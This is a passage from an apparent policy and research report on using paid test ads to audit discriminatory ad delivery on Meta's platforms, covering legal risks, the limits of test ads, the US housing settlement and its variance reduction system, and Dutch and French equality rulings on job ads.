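Criminal charges are unlikely, so the larger risk is a civil suit. X Corp., the owner of X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal court in California dismissed the suit, according to the Knight Institute's *Platform Research* page, and X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, the appeal judges seemed skeptical at a hearing in fall 2026. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits in the case could be liable for publishing true information. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

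That case concerned scraping, the automated copying of web pages, so a win for the nonprofits wouldn't directly settle the legal position of ad auditors. It would still help them, because a platform that sues over a test ad would struggle to show a loss from an ad it was paid to deliver. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, which is enough to deter a small organization.

A safe harbor would protect researchers from such suits if they met certain conditions. The Knight Institute's proposal covers research and journalism that respect users' privacy, and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, includes a modified version. Farid Johnson (2026) was still asking the Senate to create a federal safe harbor in March 2026 (*Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*). She told senators that platforms' terms generally ban the tools needed to study them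 at scale, which exposes researchers to civil and possibly criminal liability. Congress does not appear to have created a safe harbor since.

Her warning applies more strongly to scraping and fictional users than to buying ads. A test-ad auditor has the platform's permission for nearly every step, so working without a safe harbor carries less risk, though still some.

### Data protection in Europe

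Under European law, the main difficulty is the uploaded list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing sensitive data, including race and ethnic origin, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. The research exception depends on EU or national law, so an auditor may have to meet different conditions in France and Germany.

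The auditor would also need a legal basis for using the names, and would normally have to tell the people named. Researchers can sometimes skip individual notices if sending them would take disproportionate effort. A large list sorted by race would probably also require a formal privacy risk assessment before the upload. Imana and colleagues note only that using voter data may need further consideration where the GDPR applies.

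The regulation also covers organizations established in the EU when they process data about people elsewhere. A university in Amsterdam that uploaded North Carolina's voter file would therefore have to comply, even if every viewer lived in the United States.

The simplest lawful design in Europe is to target ads broadly and test for skew using the platform's own totals by sex. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, repeated the 2019 job-ad tests with European audiences. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers rights to platform data, but it doesn't authorize auditors to upload a list of people to target.

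### Checklist before launch

- Confirm that each ad offers something real and that its link works. For a job, check that the vacancy is open.
- Choose ads outside housing, jobs and credit if they can answer the question. Declare every ad that the rules require.
- Estimate how many people would miss an opportunity, or see a harmful offer, if the platform skews delivery as much as expected.
- Budget for reversed audiences when location stands in for race.
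- Check that state law and the platform's terms allow the use of the list, and set a date for deleting it.
- Get a decision from an ethics board, or a written outside review.
- Save the current terms, name the organization that will answer a legal letter, and agree who pays for a lawyer.
- Export the results throughout the run, and stop if the platform withdraws permission.

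## What test ads cannot show, and what further access would add

Test ads measure how a platform delivered the few ads that the auditor chose. A regulator or journalist usually wants to know more, such as how the platform treats all housing ads or why its delivery is skewed. A company can dismiss an audit on those grounds, and some of its objections would be sound.

### Small ads that the auditor chose

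Imana and colleagues evaluated VRS with $20 ads for products other than housing, shown for one day to voters in one state. A real apartment ad may run for a month, cover a whole city and reach people of every race. VRS could work better or worse on such an ad, and the audit can't show which.

The 2021 job audit has the same weakness, because it covered only three kinds of job. Imana and colleagues say platforms may optimize delivery more heavily for high-paying or scarce jobs. They also left out ads aimed at particular professions, because their voter data was too limited to test those ads reliably.

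Whether a few test ads can disprove a company's claim depends on the claim. If a company claims that its system never steers job ads by sex, one well-controlled pair of ads can disprove it. But Meta's promise concerned a percentage of housing ads, so a few dozen ads that aren't a random sample can't show that Meta broke it.

Large campaigns are too expensive for most auditors. Repeating the 36 pairs with $20,000 per ad instead of $20 would cost $1.44 million. An auditor could ask a large landlord or a city housing agency to run one of its own ads at a small and a large budget, then share both delivery reports. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency in a similar way. But advertisers who volunteer may be unusual, and some advertisers won't want to reveal that their ads reach a skewed audience.

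### One platform at one time

The 2021 job ads had a clear gender gap on Facebook and almost none on LinkedIn, although the ads were for the same jobs. A result from one platform is therefore weak evidence about another. Results also go out of date, because a platform can retrain its models at any time without telling advertisers.

Auditors can deal with this by repeating the test. Running the 36 pairs every four months would cost about $4,300 a year at 2025 prices. The auditor should again compare the gaps within pairs, because rival bids change with the season. Labor is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the ads. The 2021 audit took several months of research, and an auditor has to revise the method whenever the platform changes its ad categories or reports.

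### Skew without a known cause

Paired ads can rule out the advertiser's targeting, rival bids and differences in who is online as causes of skewed delivery. The cause must then lie in the platform's own system, but the auditor can't see which part. On Meta, the estimated action rate, the quality score and the VRS multiplier could each contribute. Even if the auditor knew that the estimated action rate was responsible, they wouldn't know which training data made its estimates higher for one group.

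Experiments can narrow down the possible causes. Ali and colleagues, for example, used invisible images to show that Facebook's software was responding to the pictures themselves. But each one needs its own experiment, and *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) describes how slow this work has been. Latanya Sweeney found the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013. Researchers did not trace such bias to a platform's algorithm until 2019, or rule out job qualifications as the explanation until 2021.

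Access to internal data doesn't guarantee that researchers can identify the cause of a disparity. Twitter's researchers found that its personalized timeline amplified right-leaning political posts more than moderate ones. They had the company's data but measured amplification by impressions, which depend on users' behavior as well as the algorithm, so they couldn't identify the cause.

The Meta settlement counted gaps however they arose, so a regulator enforcing it could have ignored the cause, but an engineer who has to fix the skew needs to know it.

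### A baseline that only Meta can calculate

Auditors can compare two ads without the eligible ratio, but they need it to calculate an ad's variance, and only Meta has the impression counts needed to compute the ratio. For an ordinary ad aimed at everyone within 15 miles of a city, an outsider doesn't know the racial makeup of the audience. Imana and colleagues could reasonably estimate the ratio because they had built the audience themselves, but they saw no way to make the estimate more precise from outside the platform.

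An auditor can still reach some firm conclusions by testing a range of possible ratios. Suppose the matched audience is 43% Black, and Black users may have seen up to 20% more or 20% fewer ads than white users that month. The eligible ratio then lies between about 38% and 48% Black:

| Ad's audience | Possible variance | Meets the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 43% Black | 0% to 5% | Yes |
| 50% Black | 2% to 12% | Unclear |
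| 60% Black | 12% to 22% | No |

The auditor should report the middle result as undecided, because publishing the variance from a single best guess would hide how much the verdict depends on that guess.

### Noise and estimated race as explanations

An outside figure could also differ from Meta's without either side having made a mistake. Meta hasn't disclosed the strength of its privacy noise or the number of impressions between VRS's measurements. Imana and colleagues warn that this gives Meta "plausible deniability", because the company could attribute an apparent skew to noise. They also doubt that the noise is necessary. Meta says the noise is partly meant to prevent anyone from linking an estimated race to a particular person, but anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can already make that estimate with BISG.

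Noise can explain a mismatch between Meta's figures and an auditor's in one ad much more easily than a consistent mismatch across many. Suppose noise typically moves one ad's measured racial mix by 4 percentage points in either direction. Across 36 ads, it typically moves the average by only about 4 ÷ √36 = 0.7 points. If Meta's figures differed from the auditor's by an average of 5 points, always in the same direction, noise of that size couldn't explain it. But an outsider who doesn't know how strong the noise is can't do this calculation with confidence. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require proof that the company applied its noise correctly.

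Errors in BISG don't cancel out in the same way, so Meta could report a lower variance than an auditor who uses voter records. That difference wouldn't show a breach, because the settlement limited variance in *estimated* race. To check Meta's figure, an auditor should copy its method by labeling the voter list using BISG with a 50% cutoff and building the audience from those labels. A second audience built from the recorded race of the same voters would show how much skew BISG misses.

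No outsider can compare the two sets of figures ad by ad, because Meta has given the figures for individual ads only to Guidehouse.

### Whether a platform could recognize the audit

Researchers publish their methods in detail, so a platform could probably recognize an audit. Imana and colleagues list several signs, including the North Carolina voter lists and the ad accounts that researchers use. A platform that recognized a test ad could deliver it more evenly than other ads. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

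Most research on this problem concerns models that answer queries, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface can't detect a manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold. The audit therefore shows only that the interface complies. The remedy is a second source of data, even an imperfect one.

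*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows how little a company might have to change. Suppose an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, the model approves 10 percentage points more men, and the limit is 5 points. The company can pass by changing ten women's results from rejection to approval. The auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor can verify. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor notices every altered canary among k of them, then:

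chance of detection = 1 − (1 − m ÷ n)ᵏ

If the company changes 10 of 400 answers and the audit uses 20 canaries, the chance of detection is only 40%. The paper therefore proposes a protocol that stops the company from tailoring its changes to the audit's queries.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes instead that a company can't contradict an answer it has already given, so every answer limits what it can change later. It also notes that most published audits of web platforms choose their queries without regard to earlier answers, which makes them easier to anticipate. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses what the auditor already knows to judge whether the platform is honest as well as fair.

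These methods don't transfer easily to ads. Nobody knows in advance exactly who should see an ad, so an auditor has no canaries, meaning test cases with known correct results. Two runs of the same ad also reach different people, so a difference between them doesn't show that the platform is being inconsistent. Instead, ordinary businesses could run some of the test ads from their own accounts, with different budgets and dates. If the researchers' ads reached much more balanced audiences than the businesses' ads, the platform might be treating the researchers differently. The name of the page behind an ad may also affect its delivery, so the comparison would be imperfect.

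There is no public evidence that a platform has manipulated an ad audit in this way, although none of the audits described here was designed to detect it. The audits' results make such manipulation unlikely so far. Researchers using North Carolina voter lists found skew on Facebook in 2019 and 2021, and on Meta in 2024. In the VRS evaluation, the employment and credit versions of the hair product ad stayed skewed, which a company trying to fool the auditors would probably have prevented.

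### Features that can disappear

Platforms have more often obstructed research openly. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, then called Twitter, ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Imana and colleagues add that changes to Facebook's interfaces have broken auditing tools.

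Test ads are less vulnerable to changes by Meta because they use features that paying customers also want. Meta would annoy many advertisers if it stopped reporting where their ads ran. But some designs depend on small details of Meta's rules. If Meta rejected housing labels on golf ads or applied VRS to every ad, auditors could no longer compare ads with and without VRS, though they could still compare ads for matched pairs of jobs or colleges.

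### Test ads run by the official reviewer

Imana and colleagues argue that test ads would strengthen an official review like Guidehouse's, which had Meta's figures but ran no ads of its own. Running a hundred $20 ads in each four-month period would cost $6,000 a year. The reviewer could also match each ad to its row in Meta's file, which an independent auditor can't do. Meta's commitment ended in June 2026, so a new settlement would have to provide for these tests.

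The reviewer's ads would still be small and artificial. The company also pays the reviewer, so AlgorithmWatch's 2023 call for audits entirely independent of Meta would still apply.

### Querying the platform's predictions

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann propose that platforms let approved auditors query the model that predicts how relevant a piece of content is to each user. On Meta, this is the estimated action rate. The audit would have four steps:

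1. The auditor uploads an ad and lists of people whose sex or race is known, with a separate list for each group.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person, holding factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group fall into each range of scores, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

Suppose an auditor uploads a job ad with lists of 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. If 300 men and 200 women get a high score, the gap is 10 percentage points. The auditor compares this gap with a tolerance chosen beforehand, such as 5 points. The auditor doesn't have to buy an ad, and rival bids can't affect the result.

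The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. In this proposal, the noise changes each count by 1/ε people on average, which is 1 person when ε is 1 and 10 people when ε is 0.1. Imana and colleagues calculate that the noise would require an auditor to include about four times as many people, and at most 6.34 times as many. Repeated queries about the same people would have to share one privacy allowance, so ten queries would put ten times as much noise in each answer.

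The proposal has two limits. First, the auditor has to trust the platform to run the model it uses for real ads and to report the scores accurately. Imana and colleagues consider this reasonable when the law requires the audit, because a company that cheated could face serious penalties. Second, relevance scores can't show whether VRS works, because VRS corrects an ad's delivery after the model makes its prediction. To check VRS, an auditor would also need the total values Meta uses to choose auction winners, as Imana and colleagues suggested in 2025.

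Other proposals rely on similar privacy protection. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) suggests an interface through which researchers could request totals, such as an ad's reach in each demographic group. It estimates that a major platform could build one in 6 to 12 months. It suggests an ε from 1 to 10, but 10 gives weak protection, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. *P2NIA* (2025) would have the platform release one privacy-protected dataset, so the auditor wouldn't need to query the platform repeatedly. The auditor would again have to trust the platform, because the platform would create the dataset.

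### Volunteers who share the ads they see

Volunteers can record the ads that appear on their own screens, as participants did in The Markup's Citizen Browser project. These records include real ads from advertisers of every size and don't depend on the platform's reports. Volunteers can also consent to the study, state their own race and give details that voter records lack, such as job qualifications.

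A panel could also help with the hidden baseline. If Black volunteers see an average of 300 ads a month and white volunteers see 250, an auditor can use that ratio to estimate the impressions behind Meta's eligible ratio.

Panels are much worse at measuring a single ad. Suppose a city has 1 million Facebook users, 1,000 of whom are volunteers. An ad that reaches 1,500 people in the city will reach 1.5 volunteers on average, so the auditor has to combine thousands of ads. The volunteers may also differ from other users. Imana and colleagues note that browser extensions usually work only on desktop computers, while 98.3% of Facebook users use its phone app. The platform may also object, as Facebook did when it disabled the Ad Observatory researchers' accounts.

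### Data requests under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with more than 45 million users in the EU) to give approved researchers access to data. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or measures to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). These conditions would exclude most newspapers and many advocacy groups. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators assess applications. Platforms may suggest how to provide the data, but the coordinators decide under EU rules. Researchers must first consider whether public data would meet their needs, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

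The system opened in October 2025, and coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. That September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarized a conference talk on Article 40 and described it as "helpful, but not a perfect solution".

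The EU's Digital Services Act covers discrimination as a systemic risk, so a researcher could use it to request data on how a platform delivers job ads to men and women across a whole country. The data would provide the representative sample that test ads lack. But the law concerns risks in the EU, so it is unlikely to help researchers get data on housing ads in the United States. A comparable American bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have the National Science Foundation approve researchers, but Congress has not passed it.

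### Access inside the company

In *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. They distinguish access to a model's inner workings from access to information about how a company built and deployed it, such as code, training data and internal test results. Imana and colleagues cite the paper when they ask what powers a reviewer of an ad platform should have.

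For Meta, the most useful further access would probably be permission to run experiments. An auditor could then run the randomized test of VRS that only Meta can run now, which would avoid the differences in competition that complicate the outside test. The auditor could also retrain a copy of the prediction model without a particular type of data and see whether the skew shrinks, which would give direct evidence about its cause.

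Inside access is the most expensive option for both the company and the auditor. The company has to protect users' data and its trade secrets, and the auditor needs specialists who understand the system. The company may also demand control over what the auditor publishes. An outside audit avoids that restriction, so inside access is a poor replacement for test ads even when it provides better data.

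| Type of access | Covers real ads | Can show the cause | Reveals the eligible ratio | Relies on the company's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own test ads | No | No | Yes, from the company's file | Partly |
| Queries about predictions | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Volunteer panel | Yes | No | Roughly | No |
| Article 40 data | Yes | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | Yes |
| Inside access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

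### How test ads and internal data check each other

Suppose a reviewer runs a golf ad, declared as housing, to a list with equal numbers of Black and white voters. The advertising account shows 1,500 impressions, with 900 in media markets where everyone on the list is white and 600 in markets where everyone on it is Black, so the audience was 60% white. If the eligible ratio was 50%, the ad's variance was 10%.

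The reviewer then looks up the same ad in Meta's file. If BISG mislabels 10% of each group, the file should show an audience that is about 58% white and a variance of about 8%, apart from noise. There are three likely outcomes:

- **The file shows about 58% white and an eligible ratio of 50%.** The two records agree once the reviewer allows for BISG, and the ad's true skew is slightly larger than Meta's figure.
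- **The file shows 52% white.** BISG can't explain so large a difference, but noise might. The reviewer repeats the test with 25 ads. If the average still falls 6 points short of the prediction, the reviewer has a good reason to demand the server logs.
- **The file shows 58% white but an eligible ratio of 56%.** The white people on the list saw more ads that month than the Black people did. The variance is only 2%, and the reviewer would have been wrong to accuse Meta on the basis of the test ad alone.

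With internal data, the reviewer could also check whether Meta gave their ads special treatment, by comparing the VRS multipliers on their ads with those on other ads of similar size and skew. If VRS intervened far more often for the reviewer's ads, their balanced delivery would be weak evidence about the delivery of other advertisers' ads.

The advertising account and the compliance file both come from Meta, so if the company logged an impression in the wrong market, both records could contain the same error. Facebook has made such mistakes before, including errors in data it gave to outside researchers through the Social Science One program. A panel of volunteers in Raleigh and Charlotte is a useful third source, because they can record which ads appeared on their screens.

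## How regulators and courts have used test-ad evidence

Test ads have had their clearest legal effect in Europe. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that Facebook discriminates by sex when it delivers job ads, and both cases began with a campaign group's test ads. In the United States, Meta settled a housing discrimination case before any judge had to decide what test ads prove.

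A discrimination case against an ad platform usually depends on whether one group was worse off (unequal effect), whether the platform's system produced the difference (causation), and whether the platform had a good enough reason for it (justification). Legal systems differ in which side must prove each point.

### The 2019 study and the US housing case

A federal housing official filed the original complaint in August 2018, before Ali and colleagues published the best-known evidence on ad delivery in 2019. Their study therefore didn't start the government's case, though it appeared three years before the Justice Department sued.

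The Justice Department's suit covered Meta's targeting tools as well as its delivery system. Paired ads provide evidence only about delivery, because both ads in a pair use the same targeting.

The researchers and the Justice Department made different claims about ad delivery. Imana and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the 2019 study had ruled out the advertiser's targeting and rival bids as causes of the skew. They called it a hypothesis that the algorithms had learned from biased data. The Justice Department's complaint alleged more specifically that the algorithms used protected traits. Test ads can't prove that, because an auditor can't see a model's inputs. The Justice Department also had evidence from inside the company, including employees' admission in 2018 that delivery would stay skewed even without those inputs.

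The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of US civil rights cases, classifies *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* as both a disparate treatment and a disparate impact case. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification, whatever the intent. Test ads are much better suited to showing disparate impact. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required anyone relying on a statistical gap to identify the policy that causes it. Paired ads can supply that link, since the platform's delivery system is the main remaining explanation for the gap.

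No court tested this argument against Meta. The case settled on the day the Justice Department filed it, so it sets no precedent on test ads. The remedy, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), corrects skew that arises after neutral targeting, which is what Ali and colleagues had measured. Meta also acknowledged the outside research when it explained the system in 2023. This suggests that the research influenced the remedy, but doesn't show how much.

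The 2021 job audit more directly addressed whether qualifications could justify differences in ad delivery, because it paired ads for jobs with similar qualifications. According to The Intercept, the paper concluded that Facebook could well be violating federal anti-discrimination law. The settlement covers only housing ads, so a claim about job ads would require a separate case.

### The end of court oversight

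The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on November 3, 2025, has no entry after January 2023, so neither side had asked the judge to enforce, change or extend the agreement in almost three years. The evaluation of VRS that Imana and colleagues published in 2025 had prompted no motion by then, though the two sides could have discussed it privately.

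The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, so both records stop before the oversight was due to end. They don't show whether Guidehouse completed its remaining reviews, whether the parties extended the term, or whether Meta has kept VRS. Unless the court extended the term, the numerical targets no longer bind Meta, although the Fair Housing Act still does.

The docket would show an extension, but not whether Meta still runs the system. An auditor could test that with a few pairs of ads at $20 per ad, which would probably show whether the housing label still has a large effect. In 2025, the share of impressions going to Black users differed by at least 16 percentage points between the declared and undeclared copies of the hair product ad. With 1,500 independent viewers per ad, a 16-point difference is almost nine times the standard error.

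Federal policy had also turned against disparate-impact claims by then. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give such claims low priority and to review consent judgments that rely on this theory. The Meta settlement could fall under that review, since the Clearinghouse classifies the case partly as disparate impact.

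An executive order can't amend the Fair Housing Act, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. But the order makes a new federal case based on test ads less likely, because test ads are much weaker evidence of disparate treatment than of disparate impact.

### Global Witness's job ads

Global Witness, a British campaign group, took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the method in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

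Global Witness explains in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that it asked only for adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose the objective that tells Facebook to look for people likely to click.

The British results come from Global Witness in 2021, and the later ones from the Christian news site Ekklesia:

| Where | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
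|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mechanic | 96% men |
| United Kingdom | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom | Pilot | 75% men |
| United Kingdom | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| Six countries combined | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries combined | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

Men made up 96% of the viewers of the British mechanic ad and 5% of the viewers of the nursery nurse ad. Chance can't explain a 91-point gap, which would be almost six times its standard error even with only 20 viewers per ad. Rival advertisers' bids are also an unlikely cause, because if women cost more to reach, both ads should have gone mostly to men.

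The design has several weaknesses, which matter more for the smaller gaps:

- **Different jobs.** Mechanics and nursery nurses need different qualifications, and men and women may differ in their interest in these jobs. The ads can't separate those explanations from stereotyping by the algorithm.
- **The click objective.** Part of each gap may come from asking Facebook for likely clickers. In the 2021 job audit by Imana and colleagues, the gaps shrank when they asked for reach instead.
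- **No baseline.** If 57% of the people who could have seen the ads were men, the pilot ad was 18 points above the baseline, not 25. The ads for mechanics and nursery nurses would still be far from it.
- **Short runs and mixed results.** The ads ran for two days, and the pattern had exceptions in India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (2023).

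Using matched pairs of employers, such as Domino's and Instacart, would have addressed the first weakness. But Global Witness was trying to persuade regulators to investigate, and ads for stereotyped jobs were an easy way to show a large gap.

Global Witness first complained to the UK's equality and data protection regulators in 2021. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings. In June 2023, Global Witness and its local partners complained to the equality bodies and data protection authorities in the Netherlands and France. Meta answered that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. This didn't address the complaint, because Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads by gender either, and the gaps arose in how Facebook delivered them.

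### The Dutch ruling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had discriminated indirectly by sex. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The complainants' law firm set out the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*:

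1. Showing people job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate when it provides that service.
2. Global Witness's test ads raised a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta then had to rebut the presumption and failed to do so.
4. Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures that neutralize it. It didn't show that it had done this.

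Meta's main defense was that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta conceded at the hearing that the algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and sex. This concession filled a gap in the evidence, since test ads can't show which data a model uses. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, a legal commentary, adds that Meta did not refute the argument that using sex in this way could promote stereotypes. The algorithm learns from clicks, so without monitoring it can strengthen an existing pattern.

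The complainants also alleged age discrimination, because some age groups had seen the test ads more than others. The Institute did not find age discrimination, so a measured gap in delivery was not enough for the complaint to succeed on every trait.

HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* describes the ruling as an order to change the algorithm, but the Institute's rulings are opinions and are not legally binding. Bannor's interview, 20 months later, presents the ruling as a precedent and mentions no resulting change to the algorithm. Meta had extended its limits on advertisers' targeting to the EU before the ruling, but those limits don't control how the algorithm delivers ads.

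### The French decision

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found on October 10, 2025, that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently because of their gender, and that this is indirect discrimination. Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had filed the complaint.

The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, and its spokesperson said the company was assessing its options. The deadline passed in early 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 article mentions the deadline but no measures that Meta took in response.

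### What the evidence had to prove

The European rulings depended heavily on who carried the burden of proof. Lütz (2026), in the training slides for lawyers *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, points to Article 19 of the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment in employment. Under that article, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. Dutch equal treatment law works the same way.

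This rule suits test ads because the people affected have almost no evidence of their own. A woman who never sees an ad for a mechanic's job doesn't know that Facebook showed it to men. Lütz quotes a 2024 EU directive on equality bodies, which recognizes the same problem and says these bodies should therefore be able to get the information they need.

| Forum | What the claimant had to prove | What the test ads contributed |
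|---|---|---|
| US federal court, 2022 | Use of protected traits, or an unjustified unequal effect | Public evidence of skew, on which no court ruled |
| Netherlands Institute, 2025 | Facts that raise a presumption of discrimination | Enough to raise the presumption for sex |
| Défenseur des droits, 2025 | A disadvantage by sex, which Meta could try to justify | The evidence behind the complaint |
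| Court overseeing the US settlement | A percentage of ads below the target | None, since test ads can't measure coverage |

Test ads were enough in the Netherlands partly because Meta's rebuttal was weak. If Meta had offered delivery data for real job ads, or evidence that qualifications explained the gaps, the complainants would probably have needed matched jobs and more careful controls. A US plaintiff would need that stronger evidence from the start, because plaintiffs there bear the overall burden of proving disparate impact.

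Tests of VRS could also help show whether a skew in ad delivery is justified. Under both European and US law, a platform's defense is weaker if the platform could have met its aim with less harm to the disadvantaged group. In the 2025 evaluation, Meta delivered an ad almost evenly under the housing label when its delivery was otherwise heavily skewed, though the ad reached fewer people for the same money. Meta would find it hard to argue that a large skew in Dutch job ads was unavoidable, but it could argue that removing the skew costs advertisers too much. The correction was much weaker under the employment label, so the evaluation doesn't show how well the present system would work for Dutch job ads.

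### Discrimination and a missed target

Proving discrimination requires different evidence from proving that Meta broke its numerical promise. If Meta's housing promise had also covered Dutch job ads, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions would have needed a variance for sex of 10% or less, so 83 of every 1,000 such ads could have exceeded the limit by any amount.

If the eligible audience is evenly split and 96% of a mechanic ad's impressions go to men, the ad's variance is 46%. Meta could still be keeping its promise, because that ad could be one of the 83 ads. A Dutch equality body could treat the same ad, together with similar ads, as grounds to presume discrimination.

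Meta could also break the promise without discriminating. If 90 of the 1,000 ads had a variance of 11% and the rest met the limit, coverage would be 91.0%, below the target. Nobody would need to show why those ads were skewed, and Meta couldn't defend itself by proving that men and women had different interests. But establishing the breach would require figures for all 1,000 ads.

A numerical target is also quicker to enforce. Guidehouse reviewed Meta's figures every four months, whereas rulings on the Dutch and French complaints took 20 and 28 months respectively. The test ads ran before the complaints were filed, and Meta could have changed its models before either ruling.

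The reported European rulings set no numerical limit on skew. Global Witness could rerun the same ads to see whether the gaps had narrowed, but a drop in the share of men among those shown an ad from 96% to 80% would not show whether Meta had done enough.
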